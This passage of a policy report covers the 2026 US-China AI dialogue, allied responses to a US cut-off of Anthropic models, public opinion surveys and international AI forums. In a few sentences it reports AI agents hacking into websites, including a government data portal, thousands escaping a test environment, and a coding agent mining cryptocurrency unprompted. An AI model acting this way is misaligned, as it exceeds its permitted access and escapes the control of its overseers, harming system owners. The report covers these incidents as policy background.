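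Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, asked in written comments to the news agency AFP, carried by The Straits Times, whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. On 10 November, Bessent still described the channel as something the two countries were setting up.

A recent case suggests a use for the phone line. OpenAI acknowledged that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if such agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it was unclear how one government would assure the other that it was not attacking. The line would help only if the caller knew what a private company's agents had done and the other side believed the explanation.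 Neither government has said how it would get that information from its companies in time.

At the summit, the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries and to extend the trade truce by two months. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

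Two days after the announcement, a reporter asked Guo whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI globally. Guo replied that the UN should be the main channel. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), he called the talks with Washington "integral to the vision" of a constructive relationship. Bessent named uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors as subjects for future discussion. Beijing had accepted a dialogue about risks, but its spokesperson still explained the talks mainly in terms of their benefit to US-China relations.

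### Shenzhen, 19 November

Human control was on the American agenda before the presidents met in Shenzhen. In his speech nine days earlier, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He did not mention military decisions in that sentence, but after the summit he reported an agreement about them.

China's Foreign Ministry was more cautious. In its readout, as paraphrased in Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the ministry said the two countries should prevent AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, but it did not mention specific limits on military systems. VOA did not find the military agreement in any written statement from the talks.

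Xi may have agreed to the military point but preferred not to publish it. After the Lima meeting, the Biden White House reported that both leaders had stressed prudence in military AI, and the Chinese readout left this out. But the Trump White House had just overstated China's agreement to a name, so Bessent may also have read a military meaning into a general remark about human control.

Beijing had good reason to avoid a broad written promise on military AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an adversary does. A rule for every major operation could interfere with that goal, whereas the nuclear promise at Lima did not. The experts in Concordia AI's survey had not asked for such a rule either. Sun Chenghao wanted to add countries and detail to the Lima statement, but not to extend it to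 conventional war. Foreign governments can safely assume only that China endorsed human control in general.

Even Bessent's version may require very little. TechRadar noted that neither side had explained how it would work, and Centrum.cz asked whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. If one approval at the start is enough, an army could let AI choose the targets afterwards and still comply.

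### Did the November round take place?

The White House had promised another exchange by November, and 聯合新聞網 reported that the two governments had confirmed it for the 27th. As of 24 November, the dialogue was still due that month, according to Gilad Abiri's Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). Abiri suggested that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

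By 5 December neither government appeared to have announced that the AI round had taken place. The silence is suspicious because Beijing was publicizing other meetings under the same trade arrangements. The two countries' new trade council met by video on 13 November. In Global Times' *China, US maintain trade communication at all levels*, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson mentioned that meeting and a coming session on agriculture, but the report does not mention the AI round, then eight days away. Agricultural officials met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and the ministry announced the meeting on the 25th, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026).

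He Lifeng, China's lead on AI, met the American political consultant Ian Bremmer on 4 December. 24chasa's *Хъ Лифън се срещна с президента на „Евразия Груп“* (2026) reports that he praised the results of the trade consultations, and includes no mention of AI by him.

Officials may have met quietly, but it seems more likely that the talks were postponed. The Commerce Department's 16 November chip rule is an obvious possible cause, although it did not stop the farm talks a week later. The governments may also have wanted to save any result for Trump and Xi's planned meeting at the G20 summit in Miami. Relations had not improved by the start of December, when the Trump administration warned American companies about the risks of doing business in China and Beijing called the warning a smear, as City News Service's *Daily Buzz* (2026) reported.

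If the round did slip, Washington missed its own date under the same president who had made the promise. Beijing would then learn more from the delay about how easily other business can displace AI than about American elections.

### The case for expecting little

Some Chinese experts doubted that the new talks would go far. Before the Washington summit, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University was "not that optimistic" about anything beyond a statement of principles, according to ChinaTechNews. He expected each government to take its own safety measures and perhaps share more information, but thought a joint working group was unlikely without "some accident or crisis". A week later the governments agreed on a channel, which was more than he had predicted, but they have not announced a joint working group.

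American sceptics are harsher. By Fudan University's summary, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, holds that technology talks with China have long had plenty of process and little substance. The Fudan researchers class this as one of three American schools of thought. A second wants to manage shared dangers without depending on trust, and the third regards the present calm as a pause in which each country builds up its strength. The researchers also warn that disagreements among American agencies could prevent Washington from carrying out what it agrees to, which is similar to the complaint Americans make about China's competing ministries.

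At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, several Chinese experts rejected new calls from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI down, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, a member of a national AI advisory committee, put development first and would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI strategy, compared AI with civil aviation, where safety standards and compulsory incident reports coexist with innovation. They still favoured working with the United States on safety risks.

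These views leave room for an incident channel, and perhaps for exchanging test methods, but very little for a shared limit on what models can do. Trump's refusal to slow down makes the United States no more likely to accept one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times. The sceptics are probably right about limits, but they have less reason to dismiss a channel for explaining accidents, which would not require either country to give up a capability.

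### Why did Beijing come back?

Beijing had never formally left the talks. It agreed to them under Biden in 2023, and Chinese figures were asking to resume them before Trump's officials showed much interest. The questions are why Beijing agreed in May to resume them, and why by September it was willing to discuss risks and incidents that its delegation in Geneva had reportedly dismissed as academic.

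More powerful models best explain the change of subject. In May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading state think tank, cited Mythos as a sign of how fast AI was advancing, and warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. Within China, Alibaba revealed in 2025 that one of its coding agents had mined cryptocurrency without instructions, and in March 2026 the government warned of data leaks from a popular AI agent and barred state workers from using it. After OpenAI disclosed that thousands of its agents had escaped a test environment, a Chinese internet regulator warned of "extreme loss of control".

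The two governments still disagree about where the danger comes from. China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that "certain countries" could now mass-produce cyber weapons with American AI models. In November Bessent called for American laboratories to keep their lead, which he described as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times. Both governments could still want an incident channel, each expecting the next incident to start in the other country. But alarm about new models cannot explain why the talks took all summer to begin.

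**The trade truce and the summits** explain the timing better. The presidents agreed to talks in Beijing, officials held the first exchange days before Xi reached Washington, and Bessent reported the military understanding after Shenzhen. The only date not close to a leaders' meeting, 27 November, apparently passed without a result. In Geopolitechs's view, China was already treating the AI dialogue in 2024 partly as a "cooperation pillar" for the whole relationship, like earlier climate talks. Guo's statements in 2026 fit that description. Beijing had a truce to protect, and a dialogue on AI was an easy way to show that the relationship was working.

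An adviser to the Chinese government, cited by ChinaTechNews, thought that Beijing perhaps no longer needed to link AI talks to chips, because Chinese laboratories had released so many good models since April. This is only partly convincing. ChinaTechNews cites an estimate that China has one-seventh of America's computing power, and Chinese companies were paying heavily for scarce chips that autumn. The Fudan research assistants still called chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity". A simpler reason for dropping the demand for chips is that Beijing was itself keeping out the H200s that Washington had licensed. It could hardly ask for more of them in exchange for talks, and Trump was not offering anything better.

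**Equal status** probably mattered too, though its effect is hard to separate from that of improving Chinese models. China has long resisted bilateral negotiations where it considers itself behind, according to ChinaTechNews. By March 2026, the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% on Arena, a public ranking of models, according to figures published by Fudan University. The smaller gap gives Chinese officials less reason to fear that any shared rule would fix China in second place. Bessent's talk of two superpowers also let Beijing present the dialogue at home as recognition of its progress.

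The two governments had the models to discuss and the summits as deadlines for discussing them. Chips and status look more like obstacles that had shrunk than like reasons to seek talks.

### How much was due to the change of government?

Trump's return initially stopped the dialogue for sixteen months. Biden's officials had been working towards a second round, but Trump's officials showed little interest until the spring of 2026. Under any president, Chinese models would have improved and Mythos would presumably have alarmed the American government. A Democratic administration might well have held a second round sooner, although the 2024 stalemate makes that far from certain.

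The Trump administration changed the form of the talks in ways that made them easier for Beijing to accept. In Geneva, Biden's officials criticized China's misuse of AI, whereas Bessent began with misuse by terrorists and criminals, whom both governments could oppose. He also brought a trade truce and direct access to a president who wanted friendly summits with Xi. Washington kept accusing China over AI, as the distillation dispute shows, but mostly outside the dialogue.

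Beijing's stated purpose changed much less. In 2024 its delegation said that AI should serve people and that the UN should be the main channel for governing it, and Guo gave almost the same answer in September 2026. The references to risk and the incident channel were new, and followed a year in which AI agents had begun to break out of their test environments and into other people's systems. The change of government therefore explains who negotiated and in which forum, but developments in AI probably explain most of the change in what China was willing to discuss.

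## How have American allies and partners responded?

Most American allies buy their best AI models and chips from the United States, so a change in US policy can disrupt them more than it disrupts China, which has models of its own. Since January 2025, some allies have signed technology deals with Washington, some have paid for alternatives, and several have done both.

### Technology deals with Britain, Japan and South Korea

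During Trump's state visit in September 2025, he and Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding memorandum on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. Its terms on AI include joint research, exports of data centres and models, and shared standards (Kirkwood 2026, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*). The two governments also promised closer work between CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute. American technology companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside the deal.

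The British government promised faster drug discovery and tens of thousands of jobs when it announced its technology deal with the United States. Kratsios described the deal as a sale in the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), saying the United States was "exporting its world-class tech stack".

The United States suspended its technology cooperation deal with Britain in December 2025. According to the CBI, a British business lobby, a working group of ministers had been due to meet by April 2026, and the two governments would then have reviewed progress every year. Kratsios said that work would resume when Britain made "substantial progress" in trade talks, according to TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal*. British rules on food and industrial goods, which have little to do with AI, had frustrated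 American officials. But Britain had accepted the link to trade when it signed the memorandum, which was to take effect alongside progress on a wider trade deal.

Reuters' *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports* says officials cautiously resumed work on the US-UK tech deal in February 2026, beginning with civil nuclear projects. The Russian agency RIA Novosti, summarizing the same Financial Times story, reported that the AI and quantum parts were not moving. In late October, Kirkwood still called the revival partial. Companies had abandoned some promised investments, and OpenAI had pulled out in April.

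One of the remaining disputes is over Britain's Digital Services Tax, which takes 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users. The first Trump administration threatened tariffs over the tax in 2020, and the Biden administration prepared its own before settling the matter in 2021. Only the second Trump administration has held up an AI agreement because of the tax. In August 2026 the government of Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, was reportedly willing to discuss the tax but wanted to keep it until a global replacement was ready.

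Military cooperation has gone better. In September 2026 the UK and US defence departments were setting up a partnership on AI and autonomous systems, partly to protect critical infrastructure, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026). The partnership didn't require the two countries to settle an argument about taxes or food.

BISI's *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal*, a think-tank analysis, concludes that Britain needed the deal to show that it was still attractive after Brexit, while Washington saw Britain as one partner among many. The analysis predicts that Britain will look harder for European and Asian partners. Trump's administration suspended the deal only three months after he signed it, so Britain had reason to seek other partners whoever won the next American election.

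Japan and South Korea signed similar memoranda in late October 2025, during Trump's tour of Asia. These also cover AI exports, research and standards, and connect CAISI with the two countries' AI safety institutes. The memoranda committed both governments to much less than their trade negotiations had, in which Japan pledged to invest $550 billion in the United States and South Korea $350 billion in return for lower tariffs. They also did not guarantee access to American models, as both countries found out in June 2026.

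### The European Union's AI law under pressure

In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs against countries whose taxes or regulations discriminated against American companies. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that applies to any company offering AI in Europe, was an obvious target. In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, publicly ruled out pausing the law, but four months later it proposed delaying part of the law.

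The delay became law in July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, will apply from December 2027, and those for products such as medical devices from August 2028. The EU did not postpone the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and in August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine the developers.

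The EU's delay does not look like a concession to Washington, which would probably have started with the rules on general-purpose models, because they apply most directly to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The official explanation is that technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up their enforcement authorities. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) describes the change as part of Europe's own debate about competitiveness and calls it "more cosmetic than real". In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, had also asked for a two-year pause. American pressure may have strengthened their case, but they had their own reasons for wanting a delay.

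The Commission has also kept using the law. By late November 2026 it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### Europe's plan to depend less on the United States

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed a "tech sovereignty" package meant to give Europe more control over its chips, cloud computing and AI. *EU Unveils Sweeping Tech Sovereignty Push, Balancing Autonomy with Openness* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that American companies have more than 70% of the EU's cloud market, and that the EU spends €264 billion a year on mostly American information technology.

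The European Commission's proposed tech sovereignty package would sort cloud services for public authorities into four tiers of trust, according to who owns them, where they keep data and whose laws they must obey. Every public body would have to use at least the lowest tier. The highest would effectively exclude companies under foreign jurisdiction, but the Commission estimates that only 1% of public services are sensitive enough to need it. American companies could therefore keep most of the market. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said Europe could not "afford to depend on others" for technology that keeps hospitals and power grids running (European Commission, *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience*, 2026).

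Two days before the proposal, the EU had signalled that it would align with Pax Silica, an American-led initiative that coordinates semiconductor export controls aimed at China. Jahangir finds the timing ironic, but the EU can share American worries about China and still want protection from a sudden decision in Washington.

The Commission's investment figures are an additional €120 billion for semiconductors, €200 billion for data centres by 2036 and €100 billion for cloud and AI. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) points out that these are mostly targets for money the Commission hopes to mobilize. Europe is still far from the target in the EU's 2023 Chips Act, which was to double its share of world semiconductor production to 20% by 2030. The share remains below 10%.

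Companies also dispute the cost of the cloud and AI plan. The Commission's upper estimate is €18 billion, but research for CCIA Europe, a trade body of mainly American companies, put it at €115 billion over ten years, according to ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies*. CCIA's members would lose business under the plan, so its estimate is probably at the high end.

Europe wanted more technological independence long before Trump returned to office. Von der Leyen made technological sovereignty a theme of her first term in 2019, and the EU adopted its Chips Act during Biden's presidency. Trump's second term made it easier to win support for this goal. The European Parliament replaced Google with the French service Qwant as its default search engine, and the Netherlands blocked an American purchase of the company behind its digital identity system. Both decisions came before the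 loss of the Anthropic models.

### Gulf investment in exchange for access

The Emirati and Saudi governments have offered large investments in the United States in return for access to American AI. The Emirates promised to invest $1.4 trillion over ten years, which is more than twice the country's annual economic output, so the total probably includes money that Emirati funds would have invested there anyway. In May 2025 the Emirates agreed to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those planned at home. Saudi Arabia raised its pledge from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion in November 2025, the same month the Commerce Department approved advanced chips for companies from both countries.

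This way of bargaining began under Biden. The Emirates had appointed a minister for AI in 2017 and wanted to become a major centre for the technology. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42, with security assurances to both governments, after G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. Both Biden's and Trump's officials wanted distance from China in return for access to American technology, but Trump's put much more emphasis on investment in the United States.

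The deals mostly secured chips and data centres. A government with American chips on its soil can run any open model on them, but it still needs American permission to use the best closed models. The June 2026 directive made no exception for countries that had promised large investments.

### India and Southeast Asia keep both options

India hedges by working closely with the United States while paying for alternatives that would reduce the harm from a change in US policy. In March 2024 it approved a national programme for AI computing and models, worth about $1.25 billion. In January 2025, ten days after Trump took office, its technology minister said that India would host the Chinese company DeepSeek's open model on Indian servers, which would let Indians use it without sending data to China. In February 2026 India joined Pax Silica, through which it cooperates with Washington on chip supply.

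Singapore has similarly mixed its suppliers. Its national AI programme built versions of a language model for Southeast Asia on open models from Meta and Google, and in November 2025 released one based on Alibaba's Qwen. Its engineers may simply have found that Qwen handled the region's languages better, but they now know how to switch from an American base model to a Chinese one.

Malaysia had less freedom to combine American and Chinese technology. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run on Huawei chips, the week after the US Commerce Department had warned against using them. Her office withdrew the remarks a day later. Governments can combine American and Chinese open models more easily than hardware, because they can download the models without asking either country.

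In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) argues that hedging can bring influence as well as protection. Even developers cannot fully explain how a frontier model produces its answers, and neither the United States nor China can reliably verify the other's promises about AI. Governments therefore have to rely on audits, certificates and disclosure rules, which a technically able country with good relations with both sides could provide. Tran finds three strategies in India, Singapore and South Korea: delaying commitments, aligning with one power on selected subjects, and translating between rival sets of rules.

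Tran's theory explains well why a middle power might decline to choose a side, but it is less convincing about how much influence that country would have. An auditor must be able to test a model, and the United States showed in June 2026 that it could cut off foreigners' access to one within hours. A middle power can therefore offer to certify American systems only as long as Washington gives it access to them.

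### June 2026: losing access to two models

Before the Commerce Department's directive of 12 June, about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries were using Anthropic's Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in energy, water, health and telecommunications systems, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*. The countries included France, Germany, Italy, Japan, India, Australia and South Korea. Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and the more widely available Fable 5 for everyone, but its other models kept working, as Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes. Foreign users therefore still had some American AI but lost the best tools, which was a serious loss for teams trying to find flaws in a power grid before attackers do.

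Thomas Regnier, the European Commission's spokesperson for tech sovereignty, said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and that the episode showed why Europe needed more technological independence (The Decoder, *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it showed a need to "build out and diversify" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*).

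Three days after the directive, G7 leaders met in Évian, France. President Emmanuel Macron welcomed the American recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist", according to AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). He warned that American AI companies could lose value if Washington switched off access at will, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, a guest at the summit, shared Macron's worry about a sudden cut-off.

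Although these governments talked about independence, they mainly asked for more American AI. Delegations at the G7 summit discussed making some countries or companies "trusted partners" with wider access to advanced models, which they could use to strengthen their defences against rivals such as China. In The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026), von der Leyen calls shared access a "mutual interest", and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, says the technology's potential should be available to all countries. The summit ended without an agreement, and Clubic reports that Washington turned down a request for a bilateral exemption.

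Access returned on 1 July because Anthropic had satisfied the Commerce Department, but foreign governments received no promise that it would last. IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026) reported that during the interruption France's research minister, Philippe Baptiste, had warned that an American "kill switch" threatened progress in mathematics and science. The EU, a close American partner, still had to wait for Mythos 5, which might help it defend itself. Its cybersecurity agency got access only in September, three months after the first selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

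### What did partners buy or build afterwards?

Several programmes look like reactions to the cut-off but had started earlier. The table puts the main ones in order.

| Date in 2026 | Programme or purchase | Connection with the cut-off of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Early June | Canada announces a plan to help middle powers develop an alternative to the largest AI companies | Came before it |
| 3 June | The European Commission proposes its sovereignty package | Came before it |
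| June | The Commission chooses a consortium to build a large open European model | The selection must have begun earlier |
| 17 June | Macron promises more funding for French AI | Direct response |
| July | Microsoft and Mistral agree a multibillion-dollar data-centre deal | Reflects wider worries about control |
| September | Mistral raises €3 billion | The company mentions political risks to access |

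The consortium, led by the Italian company Domyn, is to produce an open model with more than 400 billion parameters that works in all 24 official EU languages, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Standart. France's economy minister, Roland Lescure, told reporters that Europe would be "lost" if its AI consisted of Mistral alone. When a reporter asked whether the Trump administration could use access to American models to pressure Europe, he replied only "unpredictability".

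Investors valued Mistral at €21 billion in September, up from €11.7 billion a year earlier. Samsung, a South Korean company, and a fund that includes EU money led the funding round. ITPro's *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round* quotes Mistral's chief financial officer as saying that politics had affected access to AI and that customers needed to protect their supply.

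Mistral's independence has limits. It buys its chips from Nvidia, and its data centres will also serve Microsoft's cloud customers, according to CzechCrunch's *ChatGPT z Paříže se přejmenoval a do kasy přiteklo 72 miliard*. Mistral has also begun to offer an open Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on its own servers. Hsiao (2026), in *Microsoft's multibillion-dollar Mistral deal gives regulated industries European alternative to US-controlled AI*, sees the Microsoft deal as a response to customers who want advanced AI without handing control of their data to American-run infrastructure. A European hospital that uses Mistral would be much less exposed to an order like the one in June, but it would still depend on American chips when the hardware needed replacing.

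European researchers disagree about whether to respond by building more models. In a statement published by the Science Media Center and reported by The Decoder, Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", a joint investment on the scale that created Europe's aircraft industry. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe cannot build anything to match Mythos. He would secure access through contracts tied to data centre investment and backed by credible trade threats. His plan needs the threats because Anthropic could not have honoured a contract with a European customer while obeying the June directive.

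Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen says Europe lacks large data centres and the electricity to run them, and he thinks Mistral has fallen far behind, which gives another reason to doubt the Airbus plan. Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy defines sovereignty more modestly, as being able to keep using critical technology during a political conflict. A second-best model that nobody abroad can switch off would meet that standard for most purposes, but it would not replace Mythos for finding obscure software flaws, the use that first worried Washington.

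Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) compares the directive with American limits on encryption software in the 1990s, which failed because strong encryption spread around the world. Frontier models are easier to control because customers reach them through the developer's computers. But open models keep improving, and many of the best are Chinese. If the United States often cuts off its allies' access, some allied companies will probably turn to Chinese models before European ones are ready.

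### What do foreign publics think?

People in other countries had limited confidence in Washington's handling of AI even before the cut-off. The Pew Research Center surveyed more than 28,000 adults in 24 countries outside the United States between January and April 2025. In the median country, 34% had confidence in Trump to do the right thing in world affairs. Across 25 countries, including the United States, a median of 37% trusted the US to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53% for the EU and 27% for China. Pew had no earlier figures on AI regulation, so the survey cannot show how much the change of president affected that trust.

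*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, January 2026) tested whether trust in major powers affects support for military AI. The study surveyed 9,000 people online, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated six military uses of AI, ranging from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. They also rated how much they trusted China, Russia and the United States to behave responsibly in the world.

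Across the nine countries taken together, trust in the United States had no clear connection with support for military AI. In Britain, however, each extra point of trust went with 0.04 points more support, so the people who trusted the United States most would be only about a quarter of a point more supportive than those who trusted it least. Among Americans, the figure was 0.06 points. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who trusted Russia less supported military AI slightly more. Trust in China had no clear connection with support in any country.

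People's general opinion of AI mattered far more. Support for its military use rose by 0.45 points with each extra point of belief in AI's benefits, and by 0.17 points with each extra point of willingness to use military force. The system that kills without human intervention was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, at 3.89.

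Jungherr and colleagues had not planned the separate analysis of each power, and a survey taken at one time cannot show that trust causes support. The survey also took place five months before foreigners lost access to the Anthropic models. Still, the results suggest that a British government could join an American military AI project without much resistance from people who distrust Washington, as long as humans kept control of lethal force. The defence partnership of September 2026 fits that expectation.

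Governments can also have good reasons to work with the United States despite public distrust. A minister who acts on the belief that the United States is unreliable may leave banks and hospitals with weaker defences, a risk people don't take when they express the same belief to a pollster. Pollsters usually ask about a whole country or its president, but officials deal with particular agencies, and British testers may trust their colleagues at CAISI whatever they think of Trump. Ministers also have to consider tariffs and military protection, which a poll question about AI doesn't cover.

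The public has more influence when an agreement requires local construction. Kirkwood reports that the British public largely opposes the data centres that the Technology Prosperity Deal depends on. Residents could delay those projects through planning disputes, even if the two governments settled their differences over trade.

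## What happened to international AI forums when the US position changed?

Most of the international AI forums that the Biden administration joined or founded still meet. Under Trump, the United States still attends most of them, but it leads few and opposes any that might produce rules. Its allies have mostly kept the forums going, while China has set up a new organization whose members are mainly developing countries.

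### The AI summits

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Biden administration supported its goal of getting governments to agree on what could go wrong with frontier models and start testing them. Three more summits followed.

| Summit | Main text | Endorsed by | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Declaration on the risks of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
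| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministerial statement on safety, innovation and inclusion | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration on AI's impact | 86 countries and two international organizations | Yes | Yes |

China was the first major power to hold back, sending officials to the Seoul summit but not signing the ministerial statement. It gave no public reason. The Chinese company Zhipu did join 15 other companies there in promising to publish plans for handling severe risks.

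Before Trump returned to office, France had widened the Paris summit's agenda to include jobs, energy use and access to AI, and had dropped the word "safety" from the summit's name. Vice-President JD Vance then told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and the United States did not sign the declaration. Britain also refused to sign, saying that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not do enough on national security. A text that dealt more seriously with risks might have persuaded Britain to sign, but made the United States even less willing to.

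At the New Delhi summit a year later, Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said that the administration would "totally reject global governance of AI", as SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported. India's technology minister hoped that more than 80 countries would endorse the summit's declaration. When India published it the next day, the United States was among the endorsers, although Common Dreams had expected the country to stay out. The declaration relied on voluntary initiatives and created no new obligations.

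The administration had accepted similar language before. In November 2025, meeting in South Korea, the members of APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies that includes the United States, approved a pact on AI, according to Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025). Trump's officials will evidently sign a general statement about AI as long as it doesn't appoint anyone to supervise American companies.

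Other governments have learned to write texts that Washington can accept. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note that the leaders' texts from the G7 summit in Évian did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, under which AI developers report how they manage risks. Ministers had updated its reporting rules only a month earlier. The leaders agreed on protecting children from AI-generated abuse and on designing chatbots to suit a user's age. The G7 kept American support by concentrating on harms that hardly anyone disputes, while work on frontier models continued at a lower level.

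### The network of safety institutes

The Biden administration launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, two weeks after Trump's election. Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea joined the United States, which became the chair. The members planned to develop shared ways of testing models so that each institute could interpret the others' results. China was not a member and set up its own counterpart in February 2025.

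The network began with about $11 million for research on AI-generated content. Roughly a third was to come through USAID, the American foreign aid agency, which the Trump administration dismantled in 2025. The administration also left the staff of its own safety institute out of the delegation to Paris that February, and later renamed the institute and narrowed its job.

The other members carried on with the testing. Every founding member except the United States took part in a joint exercise, published in July 2025, that tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those for cybersecurity. The institutes ran the same kinds of task in several languages, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Swahili or Korean.

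In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, and the United States remained a member. The new name describes the group's method rather than its purpose. Dropping "safety" probably made membership easier to defend in a US administration that associated the word with regulation. The drawback is that institutes can agree on how to measure a model's skill at hacking without agreeing on how much skill is too much, which is the question that would affect a company's plans.

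China has begun to offer an alternative. In July 2026, a Chinese government research academy launched an initiative to pool tests and benchmarks at a UN technology summit in Geneva, and invited organizations from any country to join. It is too early to know which ones will. For members of the older network, the main reason to stay is still access to American and British testers, who see many of the best models before release.

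### The United Nations

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote, with more than 120 co-sponsors, including China. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, also without a vote, with more than 140 co-sponsors, including the United States. The titles reflect what each government wanted to discuss, but neither had to give up anything to support the other's resolution.

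That September, with Biden still in office, UN members agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue. The General Assembly settled the details on 26 August 2025 by adopting *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), also without a vote. According to UN records, the United States cast the only vote against a text on another subject at the same meeting, which passed by 114 to 1. Trump's diplomats were therefore willing to stand alone that day, but either did not think the AI panel was worth opposing alone or had not yet decided to fight it.

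In September 2025, Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reports that Washington preferred to work with like-minded countries. The UN launched the Global Dialogue on AI Governance the next day anyway, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

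In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI. The United States requested a recorded vote, which passed by 117 to 2, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Uruguay, speaking for China and a large group of developing countries, regretted "that a vote has been called on such an important matter", according to the United Nations summary.

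The American delegate argued that the panel went beyond the UN's purpose and that authoritarian governments could influence international bodies of this kind. Kratsios made the argument more fully in September 2026, when France convened the Security Council to discuss the dangers of frontier AI. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports him saying that Americans' own representatives will regulate on their behalf and that other governments "should do the same for [their] people". He also warned that international talks must not drift towards global governance.

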